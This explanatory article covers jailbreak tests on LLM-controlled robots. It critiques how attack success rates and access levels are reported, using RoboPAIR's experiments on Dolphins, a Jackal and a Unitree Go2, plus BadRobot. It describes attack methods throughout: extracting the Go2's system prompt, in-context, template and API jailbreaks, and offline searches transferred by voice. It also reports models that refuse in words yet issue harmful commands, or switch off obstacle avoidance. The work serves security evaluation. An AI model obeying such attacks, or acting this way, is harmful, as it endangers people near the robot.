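# Attacker access and query budgets in robot jailbreak results

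## Robot jailbreak tests and the terms used to report them

A robot jailbreak test is an experiment in which researchers try to get a robot to take a harmful action that its software would refuse if asked directly. In these LLM-controlled robots, a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses the robot's actions by turning a person's instructions into plans or into calls to the robot's functions. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) reported the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot, the Unitree Go2 robot dog. Researchers usually report the results of such tests as one percentage, the attack success rate, which depends heavily on what the testers could see of the robot's software and how many attempts they allowed themselves.

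### From a spoken command to a movement

When someone gives a robot a spoken command, a speech recognition program converts it into text, and this step can introduce errors. In *LMPVC and Policy Bank* (2025), which describes a voice-control system for industrial robots, a speaker hesitates over "Two... twenty centimeters to the left" and the recogniser writes "twotwenty". The language model still produces code for a move of 20 centimetres.

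The robot's software then sends the text to the language model along with a system prompt, the maker's standing instructions to the model. The sample system prompt in Google's *ストリーミングによるロボット工学*, a Japanese-language guide to streaming control of robots, reads "You are a robot controller. Use tools to execute commands." A product's system prompt can contain far more. The Go2's lists 24 functions that the model may call, so anyone who wants to steer the robot could use it much like a manual.

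A function is a named routine in the robot's software, and a function call names the routine and fills in its settings. *AgentRob* (2026) describes a controller that offers the model four action functions for the Go2: one for walking, with direction, distance and speed as settings, and one each for a greeting, a heart gesture and a backflip. Two more functions take and upload camera pictures. To carry out the command to walk and turn, the model calls a function, receives a report of the result, and picks the next call, continuing until it has fulfilled the command. A single instruction can lead to many calls. In the worked example in Google's developer guide *Task orchestration*, one request to put a blue block into an orange bowl leads to nine calls to two functions, one that moves the arm and one that opens or closes the gripper.

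Conventional control software sits between these calls and the motors, turning "forward one metre" into movements of legs or wheels. The link can be quite crude. In *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025), a script checks the first word of the command, treats the command as a rotation if that word is "rotate", and then publishes it on the channel that sets the robot in motion.

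The length of this chain matters because an attacker has to get through all of it. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, point out that tricks designed for chatbots often fail on robots because the model complies but produces a plan that contains logical errors or calls functions that do not exist. The harm also depends on where the robot is. The command "Move forward" is safe in an open room but dangerous at the edge of a drop.

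A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces much of the chain with a single model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three parts. A visual encoder turns the images into numerical features, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the movement, for instance as gripper velocities or joint torques. The model repeats this as new images arrive, and some VLAs output a short run of future movements at each pass. An attacker can therefore try to influence a VLA through what its cameras see as well as through words. There may also be no written plan that a person or a filter could check before the robot moves.

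Some robots use both designs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model talks with people and plans the steps of a task, while a VLA converts vision and language into motor control. A jailbreak rate for such a robot's planner would not apply to its VLA, and neither component's rate would apply to the whole robot.

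### The terms of a test

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it would refuse if asked directly. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term slightly more broadly, as any attack by the system's direct user that is intended to get around restrictions on the model's output, which would include failed attempts. The target is the model or robot under attack. A goal is one harmful action that the attacker wants from the target, such as blocking an emergency exit.

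A query is one input sent to the target, which returns one output. If an attacker asks the robot to block the exit, is refused and tries another wording, the attacker has made two queries for one goal. A trial is one complete run of an attack on one goal, however many queries it takes. Researchers often run several trials per goal because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The query budget, written B, is the maximum number of target queries the testers allow per goal.

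The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful jailbreaks divided by the number attempted. It is ambiguous unless the researchers state what they count as one attempt. *JailWAM* (2026), a study of jailbreaks on robot-control models, counts trials. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the name is misleading in chatbot research, where the rate normally gives the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A robot that performs each of ten harmful actions in one trial out of five scores 20% by trial and 100% by goal.

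The access regime is everything the attacker can read, send and observe during preparation and attack. With white-box access, the attacker can read the whole system, including the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. With gray-box access, the attacker can read only part of the system, such as the system prompt or the function list. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe what comes back.

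### Two teams, one percentage

Suppose a company keeps a voice-controlled robot in its lobby. Two teams test that model of robot, each with its own list of 50 harmful actions, and both report an attack success rate of 80%.

One team stands in front of the robot and speaks a single command for each of 50 goals, with no second attempt. The team has not seen the system prompt. The robot carries out 40 of the 50 actions. The other team has the system prompt, including the list of functions, and tries 100 wordings for each goal. It counts a goal as achieved if at least one wording works, and it also achieves 40 of 50.

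The robot's owner can learn from the single-command result that a visitor with a suitable sentence could make the robot perform most of these actions on the first attempt, in a few seconds and without inside knowledge. A guard who steps in after the first strange request would be too late. Locking the robot after five refusals would not help much either, because in four cases out of five the robot does not refuse. More attempts could raise the figure but not lower it, because goals already achieved still count.

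The hundred-try result supports a much weaker conclusion about the lobby, which is that someone who had obtained the system prompt and could make 100 attempts at each goal would eventually reach most of the goals. It leaves the success rate of a single attempt almost entirely open. Of the team's 5,000 queries, the number that worked could be anywhere from 40 (0.8%), if only one wording worked for each of the 40 achieved goals, to 4,000 (80%), if every wording worked for those goals. The headline figure would be the same in either case, and only the team's records could show which is closer to the truth.

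Attempts on a physical robot also take time. If speaking a command and waiting for the robot takes half a minute, 100 attempts take 50 minutes for one goal. Few visitors could spend that long in a staffed lobby asking a robot for harmful things. But if the team tested its wordings by typing them into a copy of the language model on a laptop, and spoke only the best one in the lobby, the staff would hear one short sentence. A limit on attempts at the robot would not have slowed that search, though the wording it produced might not work on the real robot. Similarly, "one spoken command" would be accurate whether the single-command team used its first idea for each goal or spent weeks developing the sentence on another system.

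Published comparisons sometimes mix success rates based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison of two chatbot jailbreaks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, which reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the testers had judged one output per harmful request. For Generation Exploitation, they had drawn eight outputs under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and judged the most promising one. Repetition alone can produce a success rate that looks like that of a powerful attack. In their own experiment on a smaller Llama 2 model, Chouldechova and colleagues used no jailbreak. They put each of 160 supposedly harmful requests to the model 50 times at a setting that makes its answers more random, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. Some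 of the requests were fairly harmless, which raises any method's success rate.

A reader who meets a published rate for a robot therefore has to put four questions to it:

- What did the attacker know? The answer should cover the model's weights, the system prompt, the function list and the identity of the model, since an attacker may have any one of these without the others.
- Where did the search for a working input run? It may have run on the robot itself or on a stand-in copy, and a search on a copy costs the attacker no time in front of the robot.
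- How many queries did it take per goal? A count of the sentences finally spoken to the robot is not enough if hundreds of attempts elsewhere came before them.
- Could a real attacker have the same knowledge, the same place to search and the same number of attempts? Huang and colleagues associate white-box attacks with malicious insiders or a full leak of the system, and black-box attacks with outsiders. For the lobby robot, that is the difference between a former engineer of the manufacturer and a passer-by.

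Published material often omits the conditions under which a success rate was measured. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define their success rates ambiguously and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation. Readers can seldom recalculate a rate themselves, because doing so requires detailed records of the individual attempts. A rate with unknown conditions still shows that the robot can be jailbroken, but the owner cannot use it to estimate how likely a jailbreak is.

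The success rate also depends on how testers define success. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that counting every failure to refuse as a success overstates the physical risk.

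## Establishing what the attacker knew and could reach

Researchers usually label an attacker's access white-box, gray-box or black-box, but these labels have no fixed meanings. Definitions of gray-box access vary the most, and different researchers put access to the probabilities a model assigns to its output tokens under each of the three labels. Comparing two robot results therefore requires the individual facts about access that the labels summarize.

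### Competing meanings of gray-box

Robey and colleagues define gray-box access partly by how the robot works. Their gray-box attacker has limited access to the robot and its language model, and the model may guide the robot through high-level functions but cannot reach or control lower-level components, such as motor controllers and output filters. These limits on the model could also apply to a robot whose attacker knew everything about it. In *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, his own account of the experiments, Robey defines gray-box access as partial access to the robot's language model, then characterises it by a system that mixes learned and non-learned parts. The Unitree Go2 also mixes them, since its language model calls ready-made movement routines, yet the team classes it as black-box.

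Huang and colleagues use the same three labels but sort attackers by what they know. Their gray-box attacker might know which language model the robot uses and which functions it offers for planning, but has no access to the motor controllers or the hardware safety filters. Their black-box attacker has no inside knowledge. The Go2 changes category under this definition. Its maker had not published the system prompt, but Robey's team got the robot to reveal all of it, including the function list, by asking repeatedly. An attacker who has read the prompt has partial knowledge, and Huang and colleagues expect gray-box attackers to gain some of their knowledge by reverse-engineering.

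Research on chatbots often uses the labels to describe whether the attacker can see the model's token scores or probabilities. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. Before it picks a token, it computes a score (a logit) for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. An attacker who sees these numbers can tell when a new wording has brought the model closer to complying, even if it still refuses.

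Papers disagree on how to classify an attacker who can see the scores but not the weights. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) calls this attacker gray-box, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much the same way. *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts the probabilities of the most likely tokens as black-box access, noting that OpenAI's API supplies them for up to 20 tokens. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts the scores as white-box access. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreaks of AI agents, has no gray-box category and excludes the scores from black-box access.

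Studies of vision-language-action models use "gray-box" in other senses. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker the weights and gradients of the model's visual encoder and of the layer that passes on its output, but no access to the inside of the language model or the action decoder. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker query the model and use whatever internal information the attack needs, but not alter the model or the robot's controller. A "gray-box" attacker of a robot may therefore have a written list of functions but no internal values from the model, or may have gradients through a large part of the model without such a list. These attackers need different skills and different leaked information, and a defence against one might not work against the other.

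### The access list

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning have long divided the attacker's knowledge into parts. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, separates knowledge of the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. It uses "gray-box" for several settings, which differ in which of these the attacker knows.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, did something similar for the black-box label after surveying 164 attacks on image classifiers. They asked whether the attacker could query the target before the final attempt, how much detail came back, and how much useful data the attacker started with and how good it was. The label covers both an attacker who cannot try anything in advance and one who has the model on a machine at home, encrypted to hide its weights, and can query it without limit.

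For robots that take instructions through a language model or a VLA, eight facts cover most of what the labels leave out:

- Weights and gradients. Could the attacker read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output? The answer may be yes for one part of a VLA and no for the rest.
- Output probabilities. Did the attacker see them, and for how many tokens? A developer's interface may return them, while a robot that answers aloud does not.
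- System prompt. Which system prompt was the target running, and had the attacker read it? Park and colleagues prepared attacks on seven chatbot models in their default state, then ran the same attacks after giving the models ordinary system prompts that described a personality. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%. Another's, on Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 54% to as little as 2%. A rate for the bare language model may therefore be far from the rate for a robot that runs it under the maker's instructions.
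- Function list. Did the attacker know which functions the model can call, and do any of them control safety features? One of the Go2's functions switches off its obstacle avoidance, and Robey's team found that a jailbroken Go2 would use it and then collide with whatever stood in its path.
- Filters. What checks stood between the attacker and the robot's motors, and did the attacker know about them? The filter that Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose examines a request before the language model receives it, and answers a blocked request with a standard message. An attacker unaware of such a filter could waste many attempts on rewording requests for a model that never gets them. Mia and colleagues treat information about the defences as white-box access.
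- Input channel. Did the attacker type, speak, place something in front of the camera, or plant text where the robot would pick it up? Mia and colleagues classify this separately from the level of access. The channel also limits the choice of attack. Some chatbot jailbreaks contain strings of meaningless characters, which are awkward to read aloud to a robot that takes only voice commands.
- Visible outputs. Did the attacker get the reply, the plan or code behind it, the movement, or a numerical score? *When Alignment Fails*, a study of attacks on VLAs, allows its black-box attacker to observe actions, trajectories or scores, which are far from equally informative. Huang and colleagues describe robots whose language model refuses in words but still produces a harmful plan that the robot can execute. An attacker who only hears the reply would take that for a failure.
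- Resetting. Could the attacker clear the conversation, put the robot back where it started and try again? With a typed interface this may take a moment, but with a physical robot someone may have to walk over and move it. A reset is not always in the attacker's interest, because some attacks work only if the robot remembers an earlier exchange.

The amount that an attacker observes can matter a great deal even when every other entry stays the same. In the experiments by Wang, Han and colleagues, the attacker places a small image patch in the robot's view to make it fail at its task, having seen only the opening frames of the run. On one set of simulated tasks the robot failed in 33.4% of runs when the attacker had seen 10 frames, and in 72.4% when the attacker had seen 40. Both figures come from the same gray-box attack on the same model. (They count failed tasks, not harmful actions, so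 they are not jailbreak rates.)

A tester should also record which parts of the attacker's knowledge and access the attack used. An attacker who has a model's weights may still only send it text. A reader told only that the weights were available could easily assume the result depended on them, even if any outsider could have obtained it.

### How RoboPAIR searches for a jailbreak

Robey and colleagues adapted their automated attack, RoboPAIR, from a chatbot attack called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which one language model attacks another. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a third model, the judge, scores the answer from 1 (harmless) to 10 (a full jailbreak). The attacker model then reads its earlier prompt, the answer and the score, and writes a new prompt. The loop ends when the score reaches a set threshold or the rounds run out.

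PAIR is poorly suited to attacking robots. Its prompts tend to ask for information, such as a story or a tutorial, rather than for commands that a robot can carry out. The code it does obtain often fails to run, as does code from other chatbot jailbreaks tried on robots.

RoboPAIR adds a fourth model, a syntax checker, which scores the target's answer from 1 to 10 on whether the robot could execute the code. The loop stops early only if the judge's and syntax checker's scores are both high enough. The team also gave the attacker model the robot's function list and some examples of harmful actions, and told the judge to consider any code in the answer. GPT-4 served as the attacker, judge and syntax checker. The target was the language model in the robot's control system or, for the Go2, a stand-in for that model.

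The team allowed ten rounds and set both thresholds at 10, the maximum. If no prompt met both thresholds, they used the highest-scoring one. Two human experts also checked the jailbreaks.

RoboPAIR needs to send text to the target and read its full answer as text. Robey writes that it works best with the function list and, where available, the system prompt. It does not use weights, gradients or output probabilities. The team deliberately chose such a method because an attack that needs only queries and answers also works on systems that expose more. This makes it practical for testing three very different systems, but it does not use the extra access a white-box attacker would have.

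The attack depends heavily on seeing the target's written response, because the judge and the syntax checker both take that text as input. An attacker who could only watch the robot move would first have to describe the movement in words to use either one.

### The three systems

Robey and colleagues tested three systems, one under each label. For each system, they chose seven harmful actions and ran every method five times per action, for 35 trials per method.

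They compared five methods. A direct prompt asks for the harmful action. The in-context jailbreak responds to a refusal with a second request that omits most of the details, while the first exchange remains in the robot's memory. The template jailbreak wraps the direct prompt in a fixed, hand-written text meant to override the model's tendency to refuse. PAIR and RoboPAIR find their prompts through automated searches.

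The white-box system was NVIDIA's Dolphins, a self-driving language model with public weights that takes a short video of a road scene and text as input. The seven harmful actions included colliding with a bus, driving through a crossing full of pedestrians and ignoring a red light, each matched to a clip from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings. No vehicle moved in this experiment, and a trial succeeded if the model wrote a plan that would be dangerous for a vehicle to carry out. Dolphins refused nearly all requests that referred directly to the video when describing the harmful action, but it generally complied when the video served only as background and the text asked for a plan or pseudocode.

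The gray-box system was the Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. The planner received a partial map of the surroundings and took typed instructions. The attackers had access to the language model and knew the system prompt and the architecture. The planner could not adjust the sensors, bypass its functions or control the conventional software. The seven harmful actions were finding a harmful place to detonate a bomb, blocking an emergency exit, searching for weapons, knocking shelves onto a person, entering a forbidden zone, secretly watching people and colliding with someone. A trial succeeded if the robot took steps that brought about the harmful action.

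The black-box system was the Go2, which takes only voice commands and passes them to a closed OpenAI model. The team asked for the same seven actions as on the Jackal and counted a trial as successful if the robot physically performed the action. For PAIR and RoboPAIR, the team prepared the prompts on a stand-in for the robot's language model and read them aloud to the robot.

The attackers' knowledge of the Jackal and the Go2 was much more alike than the labels suggest. For both robots, they had the system prompt and the function list but not the weights. The attacks differed in how the attackers got the system prompt, whether they typed or spoke, and where the search for prompts took place. The model's control over protective components, which Robey and colleagues include in their definition of gray-box, also does not separate the two robots as one would expect. The Go2's language model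 could switch off obstacle avoidance, while the Jackal's planner could not override the software beneath it.

### Success rates across the three systems

The table gives the number of successful trials out of 35.

| Method | Dolphins (white-box) | Jackal (gray-box) | Go2 (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| In-context jailbreak | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Template jailbreak | 33 | 30 | 31 |
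| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The differences from left to right across each row do not measure what an attacker loses with less access. PAIR, for example, did best on the black-box robot and worst on the gray-box one. If its row measured the effect of access, an attacker would gain by knowing as little as possible.

Too many things besides access change from column to column. Each access level has its own robot and its own language model. The harmful actions for Dolphins have nothing in common with those for the other two systems. The standard of success rises from a written plan to a physical movement, and a plan is easier to obtain because it does not have to run on a machine. The input also changes, from text and video, to typed text, to speech. None of the attacks in the white-box column needs white-box access. All five methods sent Dolphins ordinary prompts, so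 its results are black-box results on a model whose weights happened to be public.

The choice of tasks strongly affects these results. All five successful direct prompts on Dolphins were for one action, ignoring a stop sign, which succeeded in every trial. On the Jackal, all five of PAIR's successes came from covert surveillance, the one action on which the template jailbreak failed every time. Without that action, PAIR would have scored 0 out of 30 and the template jailbreak 30 out of 30. Robey and colleagues attribute PAIR's poor results on the Jackal to errors in how the resulting plans used the robot's functions.

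PAIR did better on the Go2 than on the Jackal largely because of two further actions, entering the forbidden zone (five successes against none) and colliding with a person (four against none). The Go2 total also depended on which model the team used to develop the prompts. There were 17 successes with GPT-3.5, the model the robot named when asked, and 13 with GPT-4, none of them for entering the forbidden zone. The robot and the black-box label were the same in both cases.

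Better access could not have raised RoboPAIR's three perfect scores of 35, although it might have reduced the number of attempts or the work of preparing them. The scores are therefore compatible with access being worthless and with access being very valuable on a harder target. With only 35 trials per method, chance also accounts for some of the smaller differences in the table.

To measure the effect of access, a tester has to change only one thing the attacker knows or can reach, and keep the target, the actions and the standard of success the same. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) sets up this kind of comparison for vision-language-action models (VLAs). The attacker has the model's gradients in one condition and sees only its predicted actions in the other.

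Even a well-matched comparison depends on how good the available attacks are. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to attackers who see an image classifier's confidence in its top few answers, and achieved the best results so far for that level of access. Those results were still worse than those other researchers had achieved using only the chosen answer. The extra information cannot have been a handicap, because the better-informed attacker could have ignored the confidence scores and used the stronger method. Researchers had put more work into attacks that use only the chosen answer. A low success rate for a well-informed attacker may likewise mean that nobody has yet found a good use for the information.

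### What extra access was worth on these robots

Because the simple methods succeeded, Robey and colleagues ask whether automated attacks such as RoboPAIR are necessary at all. The three systems failed against "even the most thinly veiled attempts" to obtain harmful actions. They consider LLM-controlled robots unsafe even without a determined attacker, unlike chatbots, which they say behave acceptably until someone sets out to trick them. They suspect that many other robots in use have the same weakness.

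Across these three systems, direct prompts succeeded in 9 of 105 trials and the in-context jailbreak in 101. The in-context jailbreak does not require access to the weights, system prompt or function list. The attacker needs a way to address the robot, a robot that retains the conversation, and a rough idea of what the robot can do. Watching a robot dog walk and sit down is enough to get that idea. RoboPAIR, which used the function list and a search of up to ten rounds, succeeded in all 105 trials. Its extra knowledge and searching could therefore add only four successes, three in covert surveillance on the Jackal and one in the weapon search on the Go2.

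Keeping the system prompt secret would therefore have given the maker of such a robot little protection. A former engineer with the full documentation could hardly have done better at getting the robot to perform these actions than a visitor who rephrased a refused request.

Knowledge of the robot seems to have helped the automated search. In comparisons on the same system, RoboPAIR succeeded in 26 more trials than PAIR on Dolphins, 30 more on the Jackal and 18 more on the Go2. But RoboPAIR added the function list, the examples of harmful actions, the new instructions for the judge and the syntax checker all at once, so the gain can't be attributed to the function list alone.

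There are two reasons not to assume that access matters as little on other robots. The first is that the in-context jailbreak may test a different weakness from giving in to a disguised request. Its second request may be only for a short walk, which is harmless unless the robot is carrying something dangerous or a person is in the way. A robot that obeys may have failed to connect the walk with the request it had just refused. A maker could conceivably fix one of these weaknesses without fixing the other.

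The second reason is that language models have changed since 2024. Mia and colleagues report that modern models often resist plain harmful requests better than earlier ones, but that carefully constructed attacks still succeed. If robots follow the same course, simple methods will fail more often, and knowing the system prompt, functions and filters will help an attacker more. An insider could have a large advantage over a passer-by on a robot that refuses thinly veiled requests.

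In the experiments on the Jackal and the Go2, the input channel was the hardest kind of access to get, because the attacks required physical access to the robot. Robey and colleagues regard this requirement as a significant barrier for attackers.

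## Separating the search for a jailbreak from its delivery by voice

To jailbreak a voice-controlled robot, an attacker must find a wording that works and then say it to the robot, but the search can happen away from the robot. In the Unitree Go2 experiment, every command reached the robot by voice, but the two automated attacks, PAIR and RoboPAIR, found their wordings on a computer by sending text to a stand-in for the robot's language model. Searching for a jailbreak on a stand-in is an offline search, and using the result on the real robot is a transfer. The success rates of PAIR and RoboPAIR on the Go2 depend on both the search and the transfer.

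### The Go2 experiment in order

The Go2's conversational mode, BenBen, converts speech to text and sends it to an OpenAI model with Unitree's system prompt. Robey and colleagues could reach the model only by speaking to the robot.

They first used this channel to obtain the system prompt, asking for it repeatedly until they had the full text, which is in Simplified Chinese. It instructs the model to act "coquettishly" and lists the functions it may call, in Python and TypeScript. As far as the team knows, nobody had extracted a robot's system prompt before. Their description of this step omits the number of requests, although each one was a query to the real robot and the later steps depended on the answer.

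Once they had the Go2's system prompt, they ran PAIR and RoboPAIR through OpenAI's API, which lets a program send text to the company's models. The system prompt made the API model, which stood in for the robot's, behave more like it. If every trial had its own search of up to ten rounds, each set of 35 spoken commands took up to 350 queries to the stand-in. Each round also required calls to OpenAI for the GPT-4 models that wrote and scored the prompts.

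The team could not be sure which OpenAI model the Go2 used, because its control software is proprietary. They asked the robot repeatedly, and it always named GPT-3.5, which fitted the date Unitree released the feature. A model's answer about its own version is weak evidence, so they ran the searches with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. PAIR's prompts succeeded in 49% of trials when developed on GPT-3.5 and 37% when developed on GPT-4. RoboPAIR's prompts succeeded in 100% of trials with either model.

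Team members then read the resulting prompts aloud into Unitree's iPhone app. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a security study of the Go2, describes how the app links a robot to its owner's account. The voice experiment therefore represents someone holding a phone connected to the robot, such as the owner or a person who has borrowed the owner's phone. It does not show that a stranger could get the same results by talking to the robot dog. Huang, Li and colleagues also found weaknesses that would let an outsider take over the account link, but an attacker who had done that might be able to steer the robot without a jailbreak.

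A trial succeeded only if the robot physically carried out the requested action. BenBen executes the code it generates, so a successful prompt led straight to movement. Success therefore required the speech recogniser, the language model and the function calls all to work. PAIR failed in 18 of 35 trials with the GPT-3.5 prompts, but that total does not show how often the model refused and how often it complied but produced a plan that did not work.

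### Black-box delivery and gray-box search

Robey and colleagues classify the Go2 attack as black-box because the attacker can interact with the robot only through queries. The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* likewise describes attackers who could reach the Go2's model only through prompts and responses. This accurately describes the delivery of the jailbreak.

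The search for a jailbreak had gray-box access, as on the Jackal. PAIR and RoboPAIR ran against a stand-in model that used the robot's own system prompt, and they received every answer in full as text. RoboPAIR also had the function list.

The black-box label is defensible as long as outsiders can get the system prompt by talking to the robot. The team got it that way and received nothing from Unitree, so an outsider could have started from the same position. But if Unitree had prevented this and a former employee had supplied the prompt instead, no outsider could have repeated the attack without the employee's help, even though the search, the spoken commands and the rates could all have been identical. A test report therefore needs to record separately what access the attacker used during the search and how the attacker reached the robot, and to note how the attacker acquired any inside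 knowledge.

The distinction also separates the methods that Robey and colleagues tried on the Go2. The direct prompt, the in-context jailbreak and the template jailbreak needed neither the system prompt nor a search, so "black-box" is correct for them throughout. For the "API jailbreak", the team wrote short pieces of code from the robot's own functions and read them aloud inside the template. This attack succeeded in all 35 trials. It needed the function list but no automated search, because a person who knows the functions can work out how to combine them. Knowing the system prompt can therefore replace a search as well as assist one.

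Where the attacker searches for the jailbreak also determines who could detect the search. OpenAI might notice unusual requests sent to its model, but Unitree would have no reason to see them. If the attacker instead ran a substitute model with downloadable weights on a private computer, neither company would see the requests.

### What the transfer depended on

The transfer to the Go2 relied on three conditions. The attackers could extract the system prompt, they could query a public model similar to the robot's, and their prompts were ordinary sentences that a person could read aloud. The table shows what happens to each condition if the maker changes the model or hides the system prompt.

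| Condition | Maker switches to another public model | Maker switches to a private model | Maker hides the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractable system prompt | Depends on whether the new model reveals it | Depends on whether the new model reveals it | Fails |
| Similar public model | Holds once the attacker identifies the model | Fails unless some public model behaves similarly | Holds |
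| Readable wording | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The runs with two models give some evidence that prompts can transfer between models. Whichever model the Go2 was using, at least one of RoboPAIR's two sets of prompts came from a different one, and both sets worked every time. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the same company, and the hand-written template also worked on the Go2 in 31 of 35 trials. Prompts that transfer to a robot this easy to jailbreak might not transfer to one with a stricter model from another developer.

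PAIR's results show that the choice of stand-in can matter even within one company's models. Only the GPT-3.5 prompts got the robot into the forbidden zone, and the weapon search succeeded twice with the GPT-4 prompts but never with the GPT-3.5 prompts. With five trials per action, the weapon search difference could easily be chance.

Hiding the system prompt would weaken the stand-in, because the attacker would have to guess the robot's instructions or search without them. RoboPAIR would also lose the function list, and the API jailbreak would lose the names it depends on, but the in-context jailbreak would be unaffected.

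Keeping the Go2's system prompt secret would no longer help, because Robey and colleagues published a translation of it. To make that text useless, Unitree would have to change the functions, not just stop the robot from reciting them. An attacker may also be able to get a prompt without making the model recite it. Huang, Li and colleagues copied the Go2's entire firmware, the software stored on the robot. Qu, Xu and Xiao report in *Skynet Starter Kit* that they gained full control of the computer inside a Unitree robot through prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into material that the model processes. Either method could expose a system prompt stored on the robot, but not necessarily one that the maker adds on its own server.

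### How voice restricts an attacker

When an attacker speaks a prompt, a speech recogniser transcribes it for the model and can change the wording. Longer prompts give it more chances to make errors. The RoboPAIR prompt that Robey and colleagues print for the Go2 has about 95 words, while the second request in their example of an in-context jailbreak has eight. A long prompt is also more conspicuous when other people can hear it. If the recogniser garbles a prompt and the robot does nothing, a tester who records only movement will wrongly credit the robot's safeguards. The tester could find the error by checking the transcript that the model received.

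Speech is also slow, and a robot can hold only one conversation at a time. Robey and colleagues note that robots tend to have limited computing power and cannot process many queries in parallel, and they give this as a reason to use an attack that needs few rounds. Saying 350 prompts of 95 words would take more than three and a half hours at an ordinary speaking pace, even without the robot's replies. A program can send the same prompts to an API in parallel.

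A spoken search also differs from an offline one because the robot remembers earlier exchanges. In RoboPAIR's offline search, the target receives only the newest prompt, so each attempt starts a fresh conversation. The Go2 keeps earlier exchanges in memory, so a refused request would still be there when the next one arrived. This could make the model more likely to refuse, or it could help the attacker, as it does in the in-context jailbreak. In either case, ten spoken attempts in a row are not equivalent to ten separate attempts on the stand-in. Testers who repeat a spoken trial need to record whether they cleared the conversation first.

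Jailbreaks that contain strings of meaningless characters are also nearly impossible to deliver by voice, which is one reason Robey and colleagues give for preferring RoboPAIR's ordinary sentences. However, the team got the API jailbreak, which consisted partly of program code, through the speech recogniser in every trial.

Most of these obstacles affect the search for a jailbreak. An attacker who searches by talking to the robot has to get each attempt past the recogniser, and also faces slow turns and the robot's accumulating memory. Searching offline avoids these problems, because the attacker then only has to read a short working sentence aloud and have it recognised once. A voice-only interface therefore protects much less against a prepared attacker than against one who improvises.

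### BadRobot and attacks without a search

An attacker can also skip the search on the target and use wordings that tend to work on many robots. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *BADROBOT* with 277 malicious requests for physical actions, in categories that include physical harm, privacy violations, fraud and sabotage. They assume an attacker who knows nothing about the robot's language model and can only talk to the robot like any other user, a setting they call "no-box". This excludes attacks that need gradients and attacks that refine a prompt through many queries, which they consider too costly on a robot.

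BadRobot describes three attacks. The contextual jailbreak puts a role-playing instruction before the malicious request. The safety misalignment attack adds an instruction about the format of the answer, and exploits models that refuse in words but still issue the commands for the action. In the conceptual deception attack, a GPT model first rewrites the request to describe the same physical outcome in more innocent terms. None of the three adjusts its wording in response to the robot's answers.

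Most of the tests involved no physical robot. The team built a prototype controller in which a language model receives an instruction and outputs a spoken reply and a list of robot actions. They ran it with five models, each set to give its most predictable answer, so repeating a request would have added little. The table gives the share of requests that led to malicious actions, averaged across seven categories.

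| Model | Direct request | Contextual jailbreak | Safety misalignment | Conceptual deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| Llava-1.5-7b | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |
| Yi-vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |

Fixed wordings can therefore raise the rate a great deal without any search on the target, but no single attack was best on every model. The contextual jailbreak was best on three models, safety misalignment on GPT-4o, and conceptual deception on Llava, so an attacker who did not know the model would not know which to try first. The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of request. GPT-4-turbo complied with 79% of direct requests for sabotage but 1% of those in the pornography category.

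Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tried 100 existing chatbot jailbreaks of five types on GPT-4-turbo. The jailbreaks' average success rates ranged from 1% to 14%, compared with 25% for the direct request. The jailbreaks conflicted with the system prompt, and a model that accepted the malicious instruction tended to abandon its role as a robot controller and issue no commands. A prompt that works on a bare chatbot may therefore fail to produce commands when the same model controls a robot, which helps to explain why the Go2's system prompt was useful for an offline search.

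The team next attacked four published research systems in simulation. Code as Policies writes Python programs for a robot arm at a table, ProgPrompt plans household tasks, and VoxPoser handles objects in a virtual environment. Visual Programming edits and labels images, so its results concern harmful image tasks, not robot movement. The team tested Code as Policies with ten malicious requests, and their attacks had a success rate 60 percentage points higher on average than direct requests.

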